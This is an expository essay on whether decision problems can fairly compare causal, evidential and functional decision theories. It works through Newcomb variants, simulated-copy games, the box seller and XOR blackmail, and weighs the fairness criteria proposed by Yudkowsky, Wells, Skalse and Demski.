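The first half is harder to answer. Newcomb's problem is fair only if "behaviour in that problem" includes behaviour that someone has predicted but that hasn't happened yet, and a defender of CDT can decline to include it. Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems "the lock into which causal decision theory fits as key", and he designed Gloria to fit decision-determined problems just as neatly.

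| What the outcome may depend on, apart from chance | Who does best | Does this include Newcomb's problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent has already taken | Followers of CDT, with Gloria level | No |
| What the agent does or will do at the decisions she faces | Gloria | Yes |
| Anything, including her method of deciding | Nobody | Yes |

There is still something to be said for the middle row. Any action-determined problem can be rewritten as a decision-determined one, by replacing "she pressed the button" with "she is someone who presses the button". Gloria therefore gives up nothing in the problems where CDT does best, and she gains in the others. We cannot repeat the move by widening the class again, because no theory does best everywhere once payments may depend on a person's method. The middle row also has a kind of openness that the bottom row lacks. A follower of CDT who predictably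 took one box out of sheer laziness would get the million like anybody else. (Whether someone can design a problem that passes this test and still aims at one theory is a separate matter.)

Abram Demski, who defends UDT, proposes a cleaner standard in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He says that every decision problem should come with a definite account of how agents come to be in it. That account gives a probability to each possible course of events, and we should judge a policy by its expected utility under those probabilities, before the agent observes anything. By this standard, UDT is optimal for a single agent facing a sequence of choices and chance events. Demski does not claim this for problems with several players or for uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

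MacAskill had objected to an earlier statement of this idea with an example about sandwiches. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his old beliefs, he should order avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that we should judge policies, and that "order whichever you turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by the old beliefs. This answers the sandwich example and makes the claim that a theory "gets the most utility" precise enough to check. But someone who has already seen what is in the boxes may ask why she should still care how her policy looked beforehand, and Demski's standard assumes that she should.

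### A game with equal opportunities

Wells looks for a neutral way to compare the theories too, but takes a different approach. He thinks that when everyone has had the same opportunities, we may infer that those who end up richer are more rational, and he designs a problem that meets this condition and in which EDT and CDT still recommend different choices.

In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice and sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take the box for free, and off if it holds the bill and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to set the light. The player sees the light before she chooses, unless she pays $2,000 to choose without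 looking.

Wells assumes for simplicity that the player thinks the predictor is perfect. Suppose Eva, who follows EDT, sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Buying is therefore certain to be worth $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill. The same kind of reasoning applies when the light is off, and gives these values.

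| | Buy the box for $3,000 | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So Eva will buy the box whatever she sees. Before looking, though, she has no evidence about the coin, and on that basis buying loses $2,000 on average while taking the box for free gains $1,000. She can foresee that she will buy if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells ends by asking followers of EDT why they are poor when the game is fair.

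An obvious defence is that Eva would do fine if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, and she doesn't lose money. Ahmed defends EDT on other grounds in his reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells has described any single problem in which Wells's claim is true. He extracts four problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. He adds a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up poorer. If he is right, equal opportunity does not settle the matter in CDT's favour, even against EDT.

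In any case, the game does not distinguish CDT from FDT. The light depends on a prediction, so the problem is decision-determined and not action-determined, but no way of deciding affects the coin. Gloria sees that looking and then taking the box for free gains $1,000 on average, while the alternatives described lose money, so she plays exactly as Casey does. A follower of FDT who chose between whole policies would do the same.

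Wells's idea of equal opportunity favours Casey by definition, just as the line Yudkowsky drew favours Gloria. Wells takes opportunities to be the circumstances that a person's present act cannot causally affect, such as the contents of a box. If those circumstances are equally likely for everyone whatever they choose, then in a single choice an act's average payoff equals its causal expected utility. Followers of CDT choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, so nobody can do better on average.

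### The driver in the desert

The best reply for a defender of FDT is that people routinely predict what others will do. Yudkowsky considers the objection that a predictor who pays people for their future choices is as arbitrary as one who pays them for believing that the sky is green. He answers with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which a purely selfish driver decides whether to rescue a stranded stranger. The rescue costs $20 in food and petrol, and the driver wants $100 for it. He has no interest in rewarding irrationality. He wants to avoid rescuing someone who won't pay once they reach the city, and he doesn't care how the stranger decides. People constantly make similar predictions about those they deal with, and even a faint blush can be evidence.

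This makes it hard to dismiss all such problems as rigged. The person the driver leaves behind loses out because of what she would have done, not because he wants to punish her for holding a theory.

The example doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's own definition, which lets the rules of a decision-determined problem refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. A stranger who would not pay never reaches the city, so he never faces the decision about paying. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same feature, since someone who would take both full boxes will rarely see them full. To include these cases, Yudkowsky would have to let the rules refer to what an agent would do at decisions she may never reach. That is a natural amendment, but it moves the test further from holding people to account for what they do.

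A defender of CDT can accept everything in the story about the driver. She can agree that drivers make such forecasts, that being someone who keeps promises is an advantage, and that she would gladly bind herself to pay before the driver decided. She can also pay in the city if she thinks that future drivers will hear about it, since her act would then cause them to trust her. But she denies that paying is rational once she has arrived and nobody will ever find out. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe makes the same point when she tells a one-boxer called Erica that, whatever the prediction was, Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes.

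Chloe compares people who face the same boxes. Gloria compares people who decide differently, and lets the contents of the boxes vary with the decision. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but each side calls a different one "fair". Neither side thinks it matters how a person is treated by someone who hates her theory or likes the colour of her eyes. They disagree about whether she has to take an accurate forecast of her own choice as given, like any other circumstance, or should treat it as depending on how she now decides.

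## Can a problem that looks only at actions still single out one theory?

A decision problem can pay everyone by the same rule, based only on what they do, and still leave the adherents of one theory worse off than everyone else. This happens when the problem includes a copy of such an adherent and pays people for acting differently from the copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention the simplest case in a footnote. They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose there are two buttons, and the copy has already pressed one. Anyone who presses the other button gets $100, and anyone who presses the same one gets nothing. The copy faced the same buttons and the same rule. Nobody examines the player's theory or forecasts her choice, but Fiona does what her copy does, so she gets nothing. Carl, who follows CDT, gets $100 if he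 can work out which button the copy pressed.

Fiona reasons correctly that if her decision function outputs "left", the copy pressed left too and she gets nothing, and that the same is true of "right". Both outputs are worth $0, so she falls back on some habit for breaking ties, which the copy shares.

A burglar could do much the same thing. Suppose he has studied how one householder picks numbers. He works out the combination she would choose and tries it on every safe in the street. He treats all the safes alike, but hers is the only one he is sure to open.

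The button game is decision-determined, because its rules use no fact about the player except which button she presses. It therefore counts as fair by that standard, and also by the narrower one that defenders of CDT prefer, under which the outcome may depend only on actions already taken.

### Tossing a coin

Fiona can do better if she has a coin that the copy doesn't share. Let *p* be the probability that she presses left. The copy also presses left with probability *p*, but tosses its own coin, so the chance that they press different buttons is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is greatest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2 and she expects $50. Carl now also expects $50 whatever he does, because the copy is equally likely to have pressed either button, so Fiona's rivals no longer have an advantage over her.

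A commenter on drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong post that develops two harder versions, gives this as the reason decision theories must allow random choices. Someone choosing a safe combination or an escape route also needs to be unpredictable. Tossing a coin doesn't help if the copy's coin always lands the same way as Fiona's, since they then press the same button every time.

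In the post's ten-box problem, randomising isn't enough, even with a private coin. A truthful predictor says that one of the ten boxes holds $1,000,000 and that the player may take only one box. He has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and calculated the probability that the agent takes each box. He put the money in the box the agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if several tie.

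An adherent of TDT wins with a probability equal to her smallest probability of taking any one of the ten boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and she does best by taking each box with probability 1/10. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and she has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and collect the million for certain. With a thousand boxes, the adherent's chance would be one in a thousand.

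In the button game, the winning button depends on how the copy's coin landed, which the other players don't know. The money's location in the ten-box problem depends only on the copy's probabilities, which they can work out. A version with two boxes makes the comparison easier.

| Problem | Chance that an adherent of the copied theory wins | Chance that a well-informed rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, no coin | 0% | 100% |
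| Two buttons, private coins | 50% | 50% |
| Two boxes with the tie-break | 50% | 100% |
| Ten boxes with the tie-break | 10% | 100% |

One commenter suggested that the predictor estimate the probabilities by running the simulation many times. If he then puts the money in the box chosen least often, and the adherent spreads her choices evenly, the money's location is random and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. drnickbone replied that the predictor could treat the boxes as tied unless a billion runs showed a statistically significant difference, which would leave the adherent's chance only very slightly above 10 per cent. A predictor with the simulated agent's code could also look for the places where it calls for random numbers.

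Another commenter pointed out that the ten-box problem works against any theory X if the rival has enough computing power to simulate an adherent of X. The rival can get the answer from that simulation, but an adherent who tried to simulate herself would get stuck in a loop.

### A Newcomb problem filled for someone else

The post's other problem is closer to Newcomb's. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor says he simulated an agent running TDT on this same problem, then put $1,000,000 in box B if that agent took only B and nothing if it took both. He doesn't say which it did.

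An adherent of TDT treats her own choice and the simulated one as the same calculation run twice. She therefore expects $1,000,000 from taking only B and $1,000 from taking both boxes, so she takes only B. Followers of CDT and EDT can work out that the simulated agent took only B and that B must be full, so they take both and get $1,001,000. The predictor can widen this $1,000 gap by putting more in A. With $999,000 in A, the adherent of TDT still takes only B and gets $1,000,000, while the others get $1,999,000.

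The predictor doesn't need to know anything about the person in front of him, and two people who make the same choice always get the same amount. Some commenters still thought that TDT's adherents faced a different problem. Everyone else knows that they are not the simulated agent, but an adherent of TDT can't be sure of this. Her uncertainty comes from the theory she holds, whatever she decides.

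It is unclear how similar an agent must be to the simulated one to suffer this handicap. One commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose code differs only in a comment giving the program's name. The predictor reveals that he simulated Alice. Alice takes one box, but Bob notices the difference, concludes that he can't be the simulated agent, and takes both. Another commenter objected that TDT is supposed to look for anything logically equivalent to itself, so a name in the code should make no difference.

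drnickbone worried that programs so ready to tell themselves apart would stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Bob's defender answered that the two cases differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob faces Alice and Alice faces Bob, so their positions match. In the box problem, the simulated Alice was facing a simulation of herself, and Bob is not. This may save Bob from a problem aimed at Alice, but the predictor can set up another one with a copy of Bob. He can also keep the code secret and reveal only that the simulated agent ran TDT, and then neither program can rule itself out.

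A commenter describes a variant, from a follow-up post, that treats the two theories equally. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so B is empty on heads and full on tails. Real CDT agents take both boxes and average $501,000. (The comment mistakenly gives $500,500.) Real TDT agents take one box and average $500,000. They wouldn't gain by switching to two boxes, because the simulated TDT agent would switch too and B would always be empty.

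Someone replied that followers of CDT are making an expensive mistake here and that TDT's adherents are also paying for it. If both groups took one box, everyone would get $1,000,000. A defender of CDT would not call it a mistake, since her choice has no effect on what the simulated agent did. But the example shows that an agent can come out $1,000 ahead of a rival while costing everyone, itself included, about $500,000.

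### A recipe for any theory

Skalse gives a general recipe that needs neither a simulation nor a forecast of the player's choice. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The player knows this and must take exactly one box.

| What X permits | Opaque box holds | X's adherents get | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
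| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, X's adherents end up $1,000 behind. In the third, an adherent who happens to take the transparent box does as well as anybody, but following X doesn't guarantee that she will take it. Randomising doesn't help, because the opaque box is empty if X permits taking it even occasionally.

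FDT belongs in the first row. Its adherent reasons that the opaque box would be empty if her decision function's output were "opaque", so she takes the $1,000. CDT does not fit easily into any row. If it forbids the opaque box, the box holds $2,000, and an adherent who knows this should take it. If it permits the opaque box, the box is empty, and she should take the $1,000 instead. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits something, but an adherent of CDT who understands her own theory well enough seems to have no consistent answer here.

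To set up the boxes, someone only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if anyone can use X. X's adherents also can't make the two-boxers' excuse in Newcomb's problem, that other people had better options, because the boxes hold the same amounts for everyone.

One response is that X's adherents and their rivals are not facing the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways two situations can be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences and the outcomes have the same utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition.

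Suppose X is FDT. An adherent of FDT is sure that the opaque box is empty if she takes it. A follower of CDT who faces the same boxes is sure that the opaque box holds $2,000, whichever box she takes. Their situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, the recipe never shows a rival outperforming X in the same problem.

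This reply creates a difficulty for a defender of FDT, because the same standard disqualifies many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT who knows her own theory expects to take one box, and so expects box B to contain the million, while a follower of CDT who knows hers expects it to be empty. By this standard they face different problems, so the one-boxer can't use her million to show that her theory does better. Skalse allows that they could still face the same problem if they couldn't predict their own choices.

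Another response is that X makes the right choice even though its adherents get less, just as buying a lottery ticket isn't rational even if the ticket wins. The comparison is imperfect, because a lottery player doesn't know which ticket will win, while the player in this problem has enough information to work out what the opaque box holds. Still, X's adherents would get nothing if X recommended the opaque box. The rivals are surely right to take that box, though, so on this response the right choice depends on which theory a person follows. Skalse finds this peculiar and suspects that it amounts to saying that followers of different theories face different problems.

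This seems less peculiar in the case of the burglar. The householder whose habits the burglar has studied should choose her combination at random, while her neighbours can use any number she wouldn't have chosen. Skalse's case is harder because the $2,000 is in the box and FDT's adherent could pick it up.

### What happens to Gloria

Yudkowsky argues that in every decision-determined problem, nobody can do better than Gloria, who reads from a list what each decision leads to and picks the best entry. The argument assumes that her list is correct, but no list can be correct in the button game if the copy is a copy of Gloria. If her list shows the left button paying $100, she presses left and so does the copy, which means that the right button pays. If her list shows the right button paying, she presses right, and the list is wrong again.

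Private coins solve the problem. Let *g* be the probability that the copy presses left. A player who presses left with probability *p* expects

$100 × [*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*g*].

If *g* is 1/2, this comes to $50 for every *p*, so Gloria is content to press each button with probability 1/2. That makes her list correct, and nobody outperforms her.

With two boxes and the tie-break, allowing coin flips still doesn't produce a correct list. Let *g* now be the probability that the copy takes box 1. If *g* is 1/2 or less, the money is in box 1, so Gloria takes box 1 for certain and *g* must be 1. If *g* is more than 1/2, the money is in box 2, so she takes box 2 and *g* must be 0. Both results contradict the assumed range of *g*, so no value works.

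The trouble arises because the money jumps from one box to the other as *g* passes 1/2, whereas the payments in the button game change smoothly. One of drnickbone's commenters suggested that if the predictor had to respond smoothly to the agent's probabilities, it might be possible to prove that a consistent solution always exists.

Gloria does have a correct list in the Newcomb version when the predictor simulates her, but it doesn't make her rich. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether B is full or empty, so Gloria and her simulation both take them. B is therefore empty, and she leaves with $1,000. No one else who faces those boxes can do better, so she remains unbeaten. An adherent of TDT who faces the boxes filled by a simulated TDT agent gets $1,000,000, but loses to everybody else, who can take both of those boxes and get $1,001,000.

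### Letting each theory face its own copy

Yudkowsky and Soares think the game of acting differently from Fiona is intuitively unfair to her. They propose comparing her result in that game with Carl's in the game of acting differently from Carl. Without coins to flip, each gets nothing. In the ten-box problem, adherents of any theory can have at most a 10 per cent chance against their own copy. The Newcomb version does separate the theories.

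| Theory of the simulated agent | What its adherents get | What well-informed rivals get |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the second row, TDT's adherents end up with $1,000 less than their rivals. If we instead compare the first column of figures, as Yudkowsky and Soares would, TDT's adherents end up with $999,000 more than CDT's.

This won't persuade a defender of CDT. An adherent who faces boxes filled by a simulation of her own theory is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's predictor. Anyone who thinks one-boxers' riches prove nothing in Newcomb's problem will think the same here.

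Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. It may not even be obvious that a problem needs to be converted. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* observed that a predictor could in effect be simulating a TDT agent even if nothing in his workings were labelled "TDT".

Another commenter compared the situation with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent, sufficiently strong set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. Adding that truth as an axiom produces a new set that leaves another truth unproved. The commenter was therefore pessimistic about redefining fairness to exclude each theory's special problem. The commenter thought this would be like claiming that arithmetic is complete except for sentences like Gödel's,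 and knew of no definition of "like Gödel's". Someone else concluded, more mildly, that problems of this kind can't be used to rank theories.

### Leaving some agents out

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues for a similar impossibility with a bargaining game. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. In the game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, $1 or more. If the total is $10 or less, each gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing.

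For any agent X, there is some opponent against which a rock with a dollar amount painted on it does better than X. Against a rock with "$9" painted on it, X gets something only by naming $1. If X always does so, the rock gets $9 when it plays X. A copy of X playing X can expect no more than $5, because the two copies expect the same amount and have at most $10 between them. If X instead sometimes names more than $1 against the $9 rock, it gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than $1, so a rock with "$1" painted on it would do better against the same opponent.

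Some defenders of LDT would accept a demand for $9 only some of the time. If X names $1 with a probability just under 5/9, demanding $9 earns just under $5 on average, so nobody gains by demanding that much. But X then averages only about 55 cents against the $9 rock, which is the second case of the argument.

A commenter objected that the game against LDT is unfair. The LDT agent gives $9 to a natural rock, but not to a player who has turned herself into something like a rock to get $9. Two players can therefore name the same number and get different amounts, depending on how they came to name it. The objection is good, but it doesn't apply to Skalse's boxes or drnickbone's, where the same act always brings the same payment.

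The post's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is unfair, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents either. Counting them would be like calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises. More exactly, if we admit an agent only when playing a given game against it is a fair problem, the argument about the rocks applies to every agent we admit.

A defender of LDT can consistently say that it does best in fair problems and that playing against its adherents isn't a fair problem. But then her claim doesn't cover how LDT agents deal with each other, which is one of the main things such theories were meant to improve. Another commenter preferred to have each agent play against a copy of itself. Two $9 rocks get nothing because their demands add up to $18, while two LDT agents probably get $5 each. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this comparison, which again favours LDT.

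### Asking for answers without reading the code

In *Coherent Care*, Demski tries to define decision problems. A decision procedure takes a set of beliefs, preferences and available acts, and returns an act. A decision problem takes a decision procedure and returns a course of events, possibly involving chance. It can query the procedure and use the answers, but it has no access to the procedure's code.

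Requiring a problem to look only at actions excludes a punisher who inspects people's theories directly, but not necessarily one who asks what they would do in Newcomb's problem and pays them accordingly. Demski allows a problem to depend on several decisions, though he mentions that one could rule this out.

He adds a condition about beliefs, because we can't fairly blame an agent for choosing badly if we gave her a false description of her situation. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match the real probabilities when agents choose by that procedure. He offers two definitions. One compares the beliefs with the probabilities given what the agent observes. The other compares them with what is true on the occasions when an agent is asked to choose with those beliefs, which stops a predictor from fooling an imagined agent about what she sees. The smoking lesion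 problem isn't calibrated for CDT, because all followers of CDT would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of the lesion among them.

An embedded copy passes both tests. In the Newcomb version, with FDT in place of TDT, the problem contains its own FDT program and runs it to decide whether to fill box B. It then pays according to the choice the player's procedure outputs, without ever reading the player's code.

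The FDT program takes one box, so B is always full, and a calibrated description must include this. A follower of FDT still takes only B when she is certain it is full, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so the description is true for every player. The follower of FDT gets $1,000,000, and the follower of CDT gets $1,001,000.

The result is stranger for the button game without coins, where Demski's conditions rule out the version aimed at CDT but allow the one aimed at FDT. If the copy is of Carl, and the beliefs supplied to it include which button it presses, CDT recommends the other button, so the belief is false. Nobody can set up this game with calibrated beliefs. If the copy is of Fiona, she believes that it presses left, works out that both of her options are worth nothing, and presses left out of habit, so her belief is true.

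Demski usually counts a lack of calibration in a procedure's favour, since we can't criticize how it performs in situations that could never arise. He also says that UDT identifies the best procedure for each problem that is calibrated in the first sense, but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because UDT needs a starting set of probabilities that the problem doesn't supply. Embedded copies are another reason to doubt that one procedure could be best everywhere.

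We could try banning problems that contain their own decision procedures. This would exclude drnickbone's problem, whose predictor always simulates the same kind of agent, and keep Newcomb's, whose predictor models whoever is choosing. But it would also exclude every problem in which a person deals with someone else who reasons as she does. The ban would be hard to enforce, too, because someone who had merely read that FDT recommends one box could put the million in B without running any program.

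### When the player can out-compute the predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor, a case that decision theorists credit to Gary Drescher, raises a related doubt about which problems are fair. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has less computing power than the player. The player can simulate the predictor to learn his prediction, and once she knows it, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can't simulate her, but he can foresee in general terms that she will reason this way, so he leaves box B empty. A simpler player who can't simulate him may take one box, as he expects, and get the million.

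The predictor cares only about which boxes a player will take. But how well he can predict her choice depends on how complicated her reasoning is, and some people conclude that the problem is unfair. Others reply that real bargaining often involves people of unequal abilities, and that a good theory should cope with that. The disagreement may matter less if the player and the predictor meet many times, because he can then learn what she tends to do from her record without following her calculations.

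## Who would have a reason to punish or exploit adherents?

The mind readers and predictors in these stories mostly give money away. The mind reader who pays a million dollars to everyone except X's adherents gets nothing in return, and Newcomb's predictor lets anyone take at least $1,000. Few real people behave like this. Someone who wanted to profit at the expense of a theory's adherents would have to find a choice that the theory recommends and that makes her money.

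A punisher makes adherents worse off because they are adherents, even if this costs her money. An exploiter wants to profit. She may never have heard of decision theory, and she is just as willing to take money from anyone else who makes the same choices.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a similar distinction by asking whether the agent could have declined to take part without losing anything. An adherent whom the mind reader refuses to pay has lost nothing she had, while someone who pays for an empty box when she could have bought nothing has lost money voluntarily. They think voluntary losses are also more worrying in practice. A follower of CDT may never meet Newcomb's predictor, so she can dismiss what she would miss out on. But if other people can make money from her choices, they have a reason to seek her out.

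An exploiter can't profit from Newcomb's problem itself. A follower of CDT expects box B to be empty, so she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

### The box seller

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Only B2 holds money if she expected him to buy B1, and both boxes do if she expected him to buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

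Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25 per cent chance of holding $3. He therefore gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average for his dollar, and the seller makes 25 cents. Followers of EDT and FDT see this and buy nothing.

A follower of CDT takes the contents of the boxes as settled, and asks how likely each is to hold money before he counts his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy B1 and B2, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. B1 holds money unless she expected him to buy it, so

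P(money in B1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂ and P(money in B2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding money. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and buying nothing is worth $0, so he buys. Once he has paid, his choice becomes part of his evidence, and he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, which he could also have foreseen.

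The seller can turn this average loss into a certain one. Suppose she makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He thinks about Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would, and expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and kept all his money.

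A Dutch book is a set of bets or offers that leaves someone with a sure loss. Here the loss comes from how the buyer will reason on Tuesday. He would still pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT by Tuesday.

### Can a follower of CDT keep his money?

He could try to be unpredictable, and if the seller can do no better than chance, she can't profit from him. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a slight edge is enough if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she predicts his choice correctly 55 per cent of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. By CDT's calculation, at least one box is worth 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05. On average he gets 0.45 × $2.10 − $1, a loss of 5.5 cents.

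Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A buyer that is a deterministic computer program cannot surprise a seller who knows its code.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a version of CDT that doesn't tell anyone to buy a box. In his version, an option must look best when the agent chooses it, given beliefs that already take his intentions into account. Once the buyer settles on either box, he has reason to think the money is in the other. Buying nothing fails the same test, because the seller would have foreseen it and filled both boxes. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this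 indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT, who neither gains nor loses money.

If the buyer tosses a coin to decide, the seller can watch him and empty both boxes when she sees the toss. Tossing then causes him to get an empty box, so even under CDT he shouldn't do it. Watching him doesn't obviously work against indecision that nobody can see, though Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can detect it in his brain. Schwarz accepts that if she can foresee how the indecision will end, no choice is stable. He thinks buying nothing still seems better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no verdict. In that case, paying 20 cents on Monday would be a sensible precaution for someone who expected to do something stupid on Tuesday.

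As another repair, the buyer can use a range of probabilities and judge each purchase by the least favourable one. B1 and B2 might each well be empty, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing gives him $1,000 more whatever box B holds. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this repair would work. They call the box-seller case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. It does seem to defeat the calculation they describe, but a two-boxer can apparently give up that calculation and still take both boxes.

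Schwarz finds another case harder, from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen both decisions and put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and an invoice for $100 in the one before it.

If the agent decides to swap, his current box probably contains the bill, and he is glad to pay $60 to get rid of it. If he decides to keep his box, it is probably empty and the next one holds $100, so swapping would have been better. CDT favours the swap either way, and he ends up with an empty box and $60 less. A follower of EDT keeps his box and breaks even.

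Schwarz replies that the set-up disfavours followers of CDT, because the predictor leaves a bill in the box they pick first and nothing in the box that followers of EDT pick first. Two-boxers make much the same excuse in Newcomb's problem. But Newcomb's predictor has to pay for her own experiment, whereas someone who ran Gallow's game and predicted well would pay out nothing and collect $60 from every swapper.

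### The termite letter

Followers of EDT have an exploiter of their own. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised the case, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a domestic version called XOR blackmail. (XOR is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the owner would pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and the owner would pay, or the house has termites and the owner wouldn't. The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000. For simplicity, suppose the predictor never errs.

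When the letter arrives, a follower of EDT reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, and that if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. But her payment doesn't affect whether there are termites, as comparing the two kinds of owner shows.

| | The house has termites | The house is sound |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
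| An owner who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

The owner who would pay does no better than one who would refuse if there are termites, and $1,000 worse if there aren't. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a program that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its code uses the same scheme to ask for $100 million. A program that would pay loses $100.2 million on average (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average.

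Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay. Under CDT, the owner sees that paying can't affect whether the house already has termites. Under FDT, she sees that her decision function affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. If the house does have termites, the two disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The follower of FDT says she would never have received the letter, while the follower of CDT says it would still have come and she would be $1,000 poorer, which implies that the infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

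Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail, since the predictor didn't put the termites there. She threatens nobody, and an owner who refuses suffers nothing at her hands. She simply makes sure that some good news reaches the owner in a form that costs $1,000. (A threatener, who does harm or promises it in order to make people comply, raises different questions.)

### What can a follower of EDT say?

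The "tickle defence", the usual defence of EDT in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help against the letter. According to this defence, a person who knows her own desires has already felt the craving, so she learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an owner with perfect knowledge of her own desires still pays, and so does one who already expects to pay. An owner refuses only if she is so certain of refusing that she can't work out what paying would indicate.

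A better defence starts from what she would have done earlier. Before any letter arrives, a follower of EDT who can bind herself to refuse will do so, because at that point a promise to refuse is no evidence of termites. She could therefore adopt an updateless form of EDT, which keeps to the plan that looked best beforehand. That would save her the $1,000, but adopting it concedes the case against ordinary EDT, on which she should pay once the letter arrives.

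Some defenders suggest that even ordinary EDT may refuse. To make a forecast, the predictor must have imagined the owner reading the letter, perhaps in enough detail that the imagined owner can't tell she is imaginary. The imagined owner always gets a letter, so receiving one is weaker evidence than it seemed.

Whether this helps depends on how the owner estimates the chance of termites after reading the letter. Suppose the chance is one half beforehand. If she would pay, there are three possible readings of the letter: an imagined one with termites, an imagined one without, and a real one without. Giving these equal weight, she puts the chance of termites at 1/3. If she would refuse, the same method gives 2/3. Paying is therefore still evidence against termites, so she pays. But she may think that the letter is no evidence either way, since somebody was bound to read it whether or not there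 were termites. The chance then stays at one half whatever she does, so she refuses.

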